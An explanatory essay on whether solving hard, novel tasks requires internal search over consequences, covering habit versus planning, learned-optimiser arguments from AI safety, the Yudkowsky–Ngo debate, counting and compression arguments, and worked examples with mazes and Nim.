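# Whether solving hard, novel tasks requires internal search over consequences

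## What the question asks

A person, animal or machine searches over consequences when it generates some options, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predictions and acts on the scores. According to a long-standing argument, anything that solves a hard, unfamiliar problem must do this, because stored habits cover only what has come up before. People who work on AI safety care about the argument because, if it is right, any AI system capable enough to solve such problems will be a planner, whether or not its builders meant it to plan. The rival view is that a large enough stock of learned responses, flexibly combined, can solve these problems without search.

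The alternative to search is a *cached response*, an action or answer that comes straight from stored associations, with no prediction of its outcome at the time. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of people who have moved house. They can plan a new route home from work, but may head for the old address while talking to a friend. Psychologists call planned choices goal-directed and automatic ones habitual. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, the corresponding terms are model-based and model-free.

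### One maze, two ways of choosing

Suppose a rat starts at junction A of a small maze. A left turn leads to junction B and a right turn to junction C. Junction B leads to two boxes of food, with 1 pellet in the left box and 5 in the right. Junction C leads to two more, with 3 pellets in the left box and 2 in the right. The rat gets one box per trip.

A rat that searches needs a *world model*, an internal representation from which it can predict the effects of its actions. Here the world model is a map of the maze and its boxes. At A, the rat generates four routes (left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right), predicts which box each would reach, scores the routes 1, 5, 3 and 2, and takes the highest-scoring one, left-right.

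A rat with cached responses has a number for each turn at each junction, built up over many earlier trips, but no map. The numbers are 5 for left and 3 for right at A, 1 for left and 5 for right at B, and 3 for left and 2 for right at C. At every junction the rat takes the turn with the higher number, so it too goes left at A and then right at B, with much less work.

Now the keeper walls off the five-pellet box and shows both rats the wall before putting them back at A. The searching rat corrects one entry on its map, so its four scores become 1, 0, 3 and 2, and on its next trip it goes right, then left. The other rat's numbers change only through its own trips. Suppose that after each turn it moves the number for that turn halfway towards the sum of any food it got and the best number at the next junction, and that a trip ends if the rat meets the wall.

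| Trip after the change | Left at A | Right at A | Right at B | Route taken | Pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | left, right | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | left, right | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.25 | left, right | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.625 | right, left | 3 |

The second rat wastes three trips because it relies on cached values. As Drummond and Niv explain, a cached value is the total reward that used to follow an action, with no breakdown by source, so the rat cannot subtract the one box it has lost. Search has a different drawback, which is that the number of routes to consider grows quickly with the number of turns. This maze has four routes of two turns each. With ten turns there would be 1,024 routes, and with twenty more than a million.

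Two systems can behave alike until conditions change, even if only one of them searches, so whether a system searches is a question about its internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. (A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, however the system computes it.) A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Later writers on AI safety have both used and disputed this definition.

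### Between full search and none

The two rats are extremes, and most real choosers fall somewhere between them. A chooser in between can, for example, narrow its search with a *heuristic*, a quick rule that usually gives a good answer in the situations where the chooser learned it. A rat that ignores any box with fewer than two pellets has three routes to consider instead of four. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes the same combination for language models, in which a learned policy supplies reusable heuristics that narrow the options, and search adapts those heuristics to the problem at hand.

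Another way is to stop early. A rat with a map might imagine its usual route, foresee the wall, imagine one other route, foresee three pellets and set off, having searched only two options. On an ordinary day, with no wall, it would stop after one. Even checking one route differs from a cached response, because a bad forecast would have changed the choice.

A system can also have some of the four steps without the others. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski considers a guided missile. It may track its target with a simple world model but steer by a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives. Such a missile would have *look-ahead*, meaning that a representation of the future shapes what it does now, but no search. Demski also cites plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent internal representation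 of a target.

*Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, observes that people reason about constraints first when they plan. Almost any plan for a distant trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a traveller can settle those points before comparing destinations. Human search therefore often doesn't look like a list of complete plans, and anyone who looks for such a list inside a brain or a network could miss it.

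### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, also from Conjecture, borrows names from Bayesian statistics for the two ends of the range. A direct optimiser computes its answer afresh for each situation. An amortised optimiser applies a function that earlier training fitted to many examples of situations and good answers. It is called amortised because the large amount of work needed to produce the examples and train on them is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little further work.

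Let s be the situation, a an option, M(s, a) the outcome the world model predicts, and U the score of an outcome. Given s, a direct optimiser searches for the a that maximises U(M(s, a)). An amortised optimiser computes f(s), where f is a function that training has adjusted so that its output is close to the good answer for each of a collection of past situations. The function f need not contain M or U.

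The difference is clearest when computing power is unlimited. The direct optimiser then finds the best option, to the extent that its model is accurate. The amortised optimiser reaches the best guess its examples support, and more computing power cannot improve that guess.

*Amortised search* is narrower, and means a policy that training has fitted to the results of past search. If the searching rat learned its turns by heart and then lost the map, its habit would be amortised search. It would be as quick as any other habit, and would fail in the same way if a new wall blocked the route. The other rat learned its habit by trial and error, without searching over consequences, so that habit is amortised optimisation but not amortised search. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) extends the idea to neural networks that produce text. When such a network gives a short correct answer,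 the lengthy deliberation happened in training; when it reasons at length, it deliberates afresh for every question. The paper offers this as an analogy, since "amortised inference" has a stricter technical meaning in statistics.

Strong systems tend to combine search with learned responses. In AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, a learned policy suggests promising moves to a planner, and a learned estimate of each position's value means the planner doesn't have to play every line to the end. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the Conjecture essay, treats direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum. So a system that relies heavily on learned responses may still search, and when a network is combined with a planner, the planner may not account for most of the performance.

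### Answers, hypotheses and outcomes

People use the word "search" for several different processes. A mathematician, or a program, may search over answers, such as candidate proofs or pieces of code. A proof checker can score each candidate directly, without forecasting what the world will do. A scientist may search over hypotheses about what rule governs the world, scoring each by how well it fits existing observations. A rat in an unfamiliar maze faces the same kind of problem when it has to learn whether food is behind the darker door or always on the left. In a search over the outcomes of actions, the scores depend on forecasts of what would happen if the searcher acted.

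The safety argument is about search over the outcomes of actions. A program that generates ten thousand candidate proofs and keeps the one that passes the checker has searched, but its success is weak evidence that it would plan its actions in the world.

The distinction is not clean, however. Testing candidates takes time, so a good searcher has to choose well what to test next. *Selection vs Control* describes algorithms that model where good candidates are likely to lie and can plan their next test by searching within that model. The search for answers then includes a search over the outcomes of actions, where the actions are tests. How worrying this is depends on whether the algorithm plans only which tests to run, and we can't determine that from its success rate on proofs.

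### Where the search happens

A language model could search within a single *forward pass*, one run of the network from input to output. The network's depth limits how many sequential steps a pass can contain. *Searching for Search* explains why this makes search difficult for the transformer, the design behind most language models. A layer cannot pass information back to itself, so to score options over several rounds, the network would need to learn a separate copy of the scoring mechanism for each round.

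Other network designs can do more computation before producing an output. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and found several mechanisms analogous to components of a classic search algorithm. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its internal state back into itself, and it solves more levels when given more computing time.

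Search could also take place in *written reasoning*, the text that a model produces before its answer and can use as working memory. The model can write down a move and what it would lead to, judge the result poor, and try another. Each forward pass then has to do only a small part of the search.

Search can happen outside the model, as when a program requests many attempts and keeps the best, or when the model runs code, reads the error message and revises the code. Where failure does little harm, real trials can replace prediction entirely. According to *Searching for Searching for Search*, this external search is much easier to identify than internal search, but its power is hard to judge without knowing what happens inside the network.

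Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning counts as "internal". *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) describes a model's reasoning as a deep search through a tree of considerations before each action, and on that view the model itself does the searching. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) instead uses "internal planning" to mean plans that a network's hidden states may contain before the model writes any reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) likewise treats what a model can work out within one forward pass separately.

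The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires search within "the system" but does not say whether the system is the network alone or the network together with its notes. The difference matters in practice because overseers can read written reasoning for signs of a plan, but a plan confined to a forward pass produces no text. It is better to state where the search happens each time than to argue over what counts as "internal".

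### Degrees of novelty

A *novel task* is one that a system cannot solve by retrieving, or slightly altering, solutions it has met before. The same puzzle can therefore be novel for one solver but not for another, depending on their past experience. Novelty also comes in degrees. For a rat that knows the maze above, a mirror image of the maze is slightly novel, the same maze with an added wall is more novel, and a maze with doors that open and close on a timer is more novel still.

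Whether a task counts as novel also depends on the level of description. Hubinger and colleagues face this problem when they try to count the distinct situations in an environment. A maze that differs from an earlier one in every turn is new if we compare turns, but familiar if we compare general features and both mazes have, for example, food at the end of the longest corridor.

If "novel" means "beyond the reach of learned responses", the claim that novel tasks require search is true by definition and tells us nothing about minds or machines. We therefore have to establish how far a task lies from a solver's past experience before asking how the solver managed it. This leaves open the possibility that a system could solve a distant task by combining many learned pieces in one pass, with neither retrieval nor search. Much of the dispute is about whether real systems can do this, and how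 far from their training.

### How strong a claim

The boldest version of the claim, that search is logically necessary for solving hard, novel tasks, is false because a lookup table could solve them without it. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two players of noughts and crosses who play exactly alike, though one works out the best move from the rules and the other finds it in a giant table. In principle, a table could also hold the right move for every position in chess, including positions that have never occurred in any game, and a player using it would play perfectly without predicting anything.

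No one could build or store such a table, so a more serious version of the claim is that search is necessary given realistic limits on memory, data and time. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, suggest that a network trained by ordinary model-free methods would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. A footnote adds the condition "assuming reasonable computational constraints".

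The condition counts against search as well as the giant table, because the table needs memory and search takes time. *Inner search processes are not compute efficient* points out that search also uses computation and memory that could have gone into running a better policy. The answer to this version of the question therefore depends on how many situations a task can present, how well learned responses generalize to them, and how many steps the solver can take.

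The most modest version is that capable systems tend to use search. Demski comes close to this in remarking that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside. Counterexamples do little to weaken a claim about tendencies, but such a claim also supports a much weaker conclusion about safety. Developers who want capable systems that do not plan can look for another route if search is merely the usual one, but not if realistic limits make search unavoidable. In that case, any system that solves hard enough new problems will contain a planner somewhere.

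## The argument that unfamiliar problems force search

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell published a theory of creative thought called *blind variation and selective retention*. It holds that a thinker produces "thought trials", tests them and keeps the ones that work. *Universal Selection Theory* quotes Campbell's claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". The reasoning is that when a problem goes beyond what a thinker knows, the thinker can't tell in advance which guess is right, and so has to try guesses and see which ones work.

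People don't guess at random, though. A cook whose sauce has split will try an egg yolk before an ingredient that seems unlikely to help. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts this but argues that such expectations come from earlier trial and error. Campbell argued similarly about the Logic Theorist, a mid-1950s program that proved theorems by exploring only the more promising steps. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, he described its selectivity as "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort", which could not explain a new solution. He thought this wisdom would even rule out places where a solution might lie if it did not fit the case.

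Campbell never defined "blind" precisely, though he did not mean "random". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, recounts the long dispute that followed and offers a measure. Let p be the probability that a thinker produces an idea straight away, u the idea's eventual usefulness, and v how much the thinker already knows of that usefulness, each between 0 and 1. The idea's "sightedness" is puv, and its creativity is (1 − p)u(1 − v). An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41 for creativity and 0.05 for sightedness. As creativity approaches 1, p and v approach 0, and so does sightedness.

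Very creative ideas are therefore blind by definition. Simonton counts this in the theory's favour, but it is open to the objection in *Universal Selection Theory* that nothing could disprove such a claim. The formula does not settle whether hard problems need such ideas.

Campbell's theory also requires less than search over consequences, because a trial can take place in the world without a forecast. In natural selection, for example, variants arise and the environment removes the failures. If Campbell is right, solving new problems requires trying alternatives, but it doesn't require a world model.

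### Search where knowledge runs out

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the Logic Theorist's creators, gave the idea a form suited to computers. Their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) proposed the *heuristic search hypothesis*, which holds that people and computers solve problems by generating candidate solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* equates this "generate and test" procedure with Campbell's mechanism. Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as a generalisation from twenty years of building programs and did not claim to have derived it. They expected it to hold because real problem solvers have limited processing power and cannot examine everything.

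Newell and Simon used the word "search" broadly. To solve ax + b = cx + d, a competent student subtracts cx from both sides, subtracts b, and divides by a − c. Each step leaves only one sensible next step, so the tree of possibilities never branches. Newell and Simon still called this search, though the student never compares the outcomes of different options.

Another of Newell and Simon's examples shows how a change of viewpoint can remove the need for a large search. A chessboard has 64 squares, which 32 dominoes cover exactly. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A solver with what they call "heavenly patience" could try every arrangement. A cleverer solver notices that the missing corners have the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Newell and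 Simon add that this solver may only have moved the search, from arrangements of dominoes to ways of describing the problem.

They concluded that, in general, a solver with enough knowledge goes straight to the goal, while one that runs out of knowledge risks a very large search. They also thought recognition could sometimes replace search, and estimated that a chess master may need around 50,000 patterns. The hypothesis therefore makes the need for search depend on what the solver does not know, but it does not specify how much of a new problem a solver with a large memory could handle by recognition.

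### The argument in its AI-safety form

Safety researchers narrowed the claim to search over the outcomes of actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended a version of this claim in a 2021 debate with fellow safety researcher Richard Ngo. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Gillen (2024), sets out a more systematic version. Combined with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, these versions give an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

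1. For some valuable tasks, such as curing cancer, people can specify only the outcome they want, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
2. Anyone who attempts such a task meets many varied obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. No stock of learned responses that a real system could acquire would deal with those obstacles, even if the system combined the responses flexibly.
4. The only other workable method is to search over consequences when an obstacle appears.

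Conclusion: a system that reliably completes such tasks searches over consequences.

Yudkowsky presented the conclusion as a default rather than a law, because the range of possible designs is very wide. Showing that a system searches also does not establish what goal its search serves.

### Outcomes and obstacles

Barnett and Gillen give most of the support for premises 1 and 2. A person can make a cake by following a recipe, but if told only to produce a cake, they have to find the steps themselves. The instruction to cure cancer also leaves the steps to be found. One could state a test for success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can write out the steps for achieving it.

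They make the distinction precise with mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one thing by knowing another. For a pure outcome goal, an observer who already knows the relevant facts about the final state learns almost nothing more about success from the earlier actions. For a rule such as "never lie", the observer has to look at the actions themselves. Most real tasks mix the two. A chess player, for example, wants checkmate but must also make legal moves.

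The obstacles in Barnett and Gillen's examples have little in common. An engineer building a fusion rocket may find that the steel fails its tests and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another. A programmer may have to track down a strange hardware fault. A researcher may lack a skill and have to learn it or choose a route that doesn't need it. Barnett and Gillen argue that because there could be arbitrarily many such obstacles, a successful system cannot have memorised a strategy for each and must calculate strategies as it goes.

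Their stated conclusion is mainly that such a system will behave in ways an observer can describe well as pursuing an outcome. This doesn't establish that the system searches internally, since systems with different internal workings can behave alike. They also infer that a system which has overcome a hundred obstacles will probably overcome another "in roughly the same reference class". This is reasonable, but the more the next obstacle resembles the last hundred, the more likely it is that learned responses would also be enough to overcome it. The argument for search therefore depends on obstacles that differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters.

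### Why variety favours search

Yudkowsky defended premise 3 by comparing a goal with a rulebook. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. An official who only followed rules would need an unmanageable number of them to cover every case, but one who understands the goal and can foresee results needs very few.

Hubinger and colleagues put a similar thought into a formula. They measure optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training can tune responses to particular situations, or it can build a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Building that system costs f(x) bits, and the remaining bits have to be shared among the N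 situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation. The last term is not divided by N because the system can direct all its searching at the situation in front of it. It pays to add search until one more bit of it would cost N bits of training, or until the training bits run out.

Some invented figures show the effect. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits per situation, tuning only | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation, with search |
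|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are only two kinds of situation, but when there are two hundred, all the training goes into building the searcher. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in biology. Evolution's optimisation had to be spread over a great variety of circumstances, so plants evolved simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimising on the spot.

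The result depends heavily on the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy. If two policies would serve for all two hundred situations, N is 2 and search is barely worth having. If learned responses combine and transfer well, N is much smaller than the number of situations suggests, and the formula gives no way to estimate it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

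Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the effort needed to build a searcher hardly depends on how varied the environment is, though they concede in a footnote that it will not be completely independent. But good searchers usually exploit knowledge of their domain. Some logic problems that are intractable in general become easy when the formulas have a special form, and a searcher that cannot detect the form does an enormous amount of unnecessary work. Their second argument for search, that it is a compact way to encode a complicated policy, does not rely on this formula.

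### When the forecasts are wrong

Search helps with novel problems only if the searcher can identify the available options, predict their results and judge those results correctly. Critics of Hubinger and colleagues made this point soon after the paper appeared. If someone adds timed doors to a maze, for example, a rat with a map of the maze is no better off than a rat with habits, because the map is now wrong too.

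Defenders answered that heuristics do fairly well in a varied environment, but some search does better, and more search does better still. This assumes that the forecasts are good enough. With a poor world model, more search can turn up options that the model overrates.

Barnett and Gillen have a better answer. They argue that a system that does new science must identify gaps in its knowledge and take steps to fill them, for example by planning an experiment to measure a constant. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2021. To choose an experiment, a scientist looks for a set-up whose results would distinguish between rival hypotheses, which is itself a search over consequences. Planning can thus improve the world model that later planning relies on. But a system whose forecasts are nearly worthless may at first have nothing better than Campbell's blind trials. This is a problem for premise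 4, at least where trials take few resources and mistakes do little harm.

The critics also suspected that a big enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance, even if adding search would raise it further. One reply was a game in which two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string. After each turn, a function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a scrambled one of fixed length. The first player wins if, after ten turns, the string written in binary starts with a 1. Changing one letter changes the scrambled string beyond recognition, so past games don't help a player choose moves. A player who can run the function only has to check the 1,024 possible sequences of moves.

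The person who made the original claim accepted the reply and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of a realistic task. Premise 3 similarly depends on how closely a real task, such as curing cancer, resembles the scrambling game. If the two are alike, old solutions are useless and only search will work. Biology has far more pattern than the game, but nobody knows whether it has enough for a solver to succeed with stored knowledge alone.

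### Ngo's doubts

Ngo thought that a system might understand the world without pursuing goals in it. He suggested that a system trained mostly to predict could lack many of the mechanisms that people use to get what they want. His example was GPT-3, a language model that could do some reasoning but showed little sign of having goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a vast collection of memorised shallow patterns. He doubted that making such models larger would be enough to produce general intelligence.

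They came closer to agreement on mathematics. Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without any goals about the world. Yudkowsky objected that human mathematicians pursue goals, as when they prove one result on the way to another. But he allowed that a machine might prove a hard theorem by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with a deep search through possible proofs. He thought science was different because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. On this account, premises 1 and 2 may be true of a hard theorem even though proving it takes only a search over answers.

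Ngo also suggested that planning ability comes in degrees. An AI might run experiments competently for a few days and then lose track of its work, because nobody had trained it to follow anything for longer. Yudkowsky warned that such limits can fail, and recalled a language model that was trained on short passages but could handle ones about ten times as long. Ngo was not surprised by an extension of that size. Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky had used an analogy with driving to explain why he expected abilities to develop together. He said that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without making it nearly able to drive blue ones, since the two skills share almost everything. He thought that the skills behind hard research overlap in the same way with the skills behind getting one's way in the world. The analogy illustrates his view but does not support it, because Ngo was questioning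 how much those skills overlap.

Ngo raised a more basic doubt about whether *consequentialism*, Yudkowsky's term for choosing actions by their results, was precise enough to yield any predictions. Yudkowsky compared it to calculus, saying that nobody demands predictions from calculus itself, but asks whether the planets fit the mathematics. Ngo answered that it is clear how calculus applies to planets, but much less clear how consequentialism applies to minds.

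Ngo had reason to press the point, because Yudkowsky said at one stage that the work is consequentialist, not the system that does it, so even a mindless time machine that output successful plans would qualify. A giant lookup table would qualify too. If "consequentialism" covers every way of reliably getting results, then hard tasks trivially require it, and only premise 4 connects that requirement to what happens inside the solver.

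### Minds made of many heuristics

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope object to the idea that a mind is one search serving one goal. Their *shard theory* describes human values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. One shard might move a person towards food when food is near, and another towards a friend who looks upset. A shard can lead to planning when planning helps, but no shard controls behaviour all the time, and much behaviour involves little planning.

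Turner and Pope can accept that capable minds search, but they deny that search organises everything else. On their view, a system could plan its way round an obstacle in the laboratory and still act from habit in most other situations. This leaves the argument with a weaker conclusion, that the system searches in some contexts.

Yudkowsky had already accepted some of this in the debate with Ngo. He said that when a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur throughout its brain, and the cat later uses the adjusted patterns without any obvious search. He thought that people also contain only fragments of consequentialism, which work to the extent that they add up to something like a search for results. But people also plan explicitly, which he thought was part of why they have spaceships and cats do not. Yudkowsky and shard theorists therefore disagree mostly about what happens as a system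 becomes more capable. Yudkowsky expected the fragments to fit together more and more closely, because a system whose parts work against each other fails at difficult tasks, but shard theorists see less reason to expect this.

### What would test each premise

The premises call for different evidence, and a result that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would weaken it |
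|---|---|---|
| 1. People can specify only the outcome | Proofs and research by AI systems | Success by following steps that people laid down in advance |
| 2. Obstacles are varied and unforeseen | The same proofs and research; ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules | Obstacles that turn out to be variations on familiar ones |
| 3. Learned responses fall short | Counting arguments; experts who act on the first option they recognise; chess moves chosen at a glance; skills learned from past search; language models that answer in a single forward pass | Success without search on tasks far from past experience |
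| 4. Only search over consequences fills the gap | Theorems about world models and step-by-step computation; revaluation tests, which change an outcome and see whether behaviour changes at once; look-ahead inside game-playing networks; written reasoning; what systems gain on ARC-AGI from extra work at test time | Success on such tasks through real trials, further training or a search over answers alone |

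## Why a store of answers runs out: counting and compression

The simplest argument for premise 3, that learned responses fall short, is that a system would have to store too many of them. Philosophers calculated how many while debating the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that passes an hour-long test from memory. Programmers record every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side always makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recordings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the recordings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster",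 because the programmers had thought of every good reply in advance.

Block also estimated how many conversations his machine would have to store. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense (an arbitrary figure, as Block admits) and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. There are then 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. A smaller version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, but the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

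None of this troubled Block, because his argument that sensible behaviour does not guarantee intelligence only required the machine to be logically possible. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, the recordings might fit inside something the size of a head.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a memorizing machine could pass in the physical world. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a memory of M bits can cover only about log₂ M bits of conversation. He found that a memory filling the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, would cover about 610 bits, or 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if the machine can fetch its answers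 no faster than light, and to less than 6 seconds for a memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density.

### From a table to a pamphlet

It is hard to say exactly which replies in a conversation are sensible, so Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), chose a simpler task. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book, and visitors hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to be summed. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, with the correct sum at the end of each path. The book therefore needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even with Levesque's generous estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial book would be useless, because even with 10²⁰ sums, which Levesque considered the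 most anyone could then store, the chance that it covered a random list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

The same person could do the job with a pamphlet that lists the sums of all pairs of single digits and explains how to work through the columns and carry. In Levesque's version, adding one digit to the running total takes three look-ups, so adding twenty ten-digit numbers takes 600. He also describes versions that store larger pieces.

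| What the person stores | Entries | Look-ups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of every list of twenty numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| The sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 20, plus the carrying |
| The sum of every pair of two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 300 |
| The sum of every pair of digits | 100 | 600 |

The counting argument rules out only the method in the first row. The other methods also rely on stored answers, but they can cover all 10²⁰⁰ lists because every list breaks down into the same few pieces. None of them involves search, since the person never compares options or predicts where they would lead. Premise 3 is that learned responses would fall short even if a system combined them flexibly, and the pamphlet is such a combination. So the counting argument alone does not establish premise 3.

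### Why training might favour a searcher

A second argument concerns how short a replacement for the table could be. The *description length* of a policy is the number of bits in the shortest program that carries it out, in some fixed programming language. Switching to another general-purpose language adds at most the length of a translator between the two languages, and that length is the same for every policy.

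Most policies have no description much shorter than a table of their actions. If there are N situations and two actions, there are 2ᴺ policies, but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one policy in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. Useful policies are exceptions because they follow from something compact, such as the rules of a game.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour short descriptions, and that a search procedure can describe a long policy very briefly. They give the example of a system that receives a plan of a maze and has to output a route. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, while a general routine for solving mazes might take 300 characters of code, or 2,400 bits. Training that selects for short programs could therefore produce a system that solves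 every maze, even though it trained on only one.

They expect this preference because a network has limited room, developers often penalise complexity, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But they are much less sure about real training than about an idealised process that looks for the shortest source code, because training usually improves a network by small steps, and a partly built search procedure may be no better than none. They also note that evolution has to specify a brain indirectly, through DNA, which pushes it toward a compact design. Ordinary training lacks that pressure because it sets each connection in a network directly.

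A network without loops needs a separate copy of a mechanism for each repetition, so a procedure that is short as code may be very large as a network. If the network's depth is fixed, it may be unable to carry out the procedure at all.

### Simple rules with a complicated best policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the best policy for an environment can be far more complex than the environment's rules. In their environment, the state is a single number s between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. A parameter H sets roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With H = 4, action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part of the result. Action 1 does the same but also adds 1/16. The agent earns 1 point on every step that begins with s at one half or more, and loses a small amount each time it uses action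 1.

When s is written in binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the agent earns a point when the first digit is 1. If s is 0.10110, action 0 gives 0.0110, and action 1 gives 0.0111, which has an extra 1 in fourth place. Three steps later this 1 reaches first place and the agent earns a point. The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when the fifth digit of s is 0.

This policy switches between the two actions every 1/32, so its graph has 32 pieces, while the graph of each action's effect has at most three. The number of pieces doubles each time H rises by 1 and exceeds two million at H = 20. Dong and colleagues also proved that for a network of fixed depth to reach 92% of the best possible reward, its width must grow faster than any polynomial in H.

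The effect also appears in other environments. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments at random, with at most four pieces for each action, and found that 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. When they built in sharper fluctuations, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment, a model-free learner with more than 16,000 hidden units was still far below the best reward after a million attempts, while planning only three steps ahead with a learned world model was enough to reach it.

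However, the policy that takes two million pieces to draw can also be written as a one-line rule: take action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0. An agent that follows this rule gets the best possible reward without planning. The number of pieces measures how hard the policy is for a shallow network to represent, but it is a poor guide to the policy's description length. The theorem therefore shows that planners can beat shallow networks, but not that only planners can do well.

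The results on realistic tasks were mixed. Planning four steps ahead clearly improved a simulated humanoid's performance. But in several other robotics tasks, including turning a cube with a robot hand, large enough networks matched the best known performance without planning. In those tasks, planning sped up learning but did not improve final performance. Dong and colleagues also point out that the best policy can instead be simple while the environment's rules are complicated. A thermostat, for example, can control a room well without a model of the weather.

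### Nim, with search and without

Nim is small enough to test both arguments by hand. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps contain 1, 2 and 2 counters. A player who searches considers each move, the opponent's replies, and so on to the end of the game. The search is easier if the player first notices that whoever has to move from heaps of 1 and 1 always loses.

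| Move | Heaps left | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Take the single counter | 2, 2 | Win: if the opponent clears a heap, clear the other; if the opponent takes one counter, take one from the other heap, leaving 1, 1 |
| Take one counter from a heap of 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Loss: the opponent clears the heap of 2, leaving 1, 1 |
| Clear a heap of 2 | 1, 2 | Loss: the opponent takes one counter from the heap of 2, leaving 1, 1 |

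A player can also find a winning move, whenever one exists, by following a rule that involves no looking ahead. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, one below the other, and marks every column that contains an odd number of 1s. Programmers call this operation *exclusive-or*. The player then makes a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. For heaps of 20, 27 and 45, the calculation looks like this.

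| Heap | 32s | 16s | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd? | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

To make every column even, the player has to change the digits of one heap in the 32s and 2s columns. Changing them in the heap of 45 gives 001111, which is 15, so the winning move is to take 30 counters from that heap.

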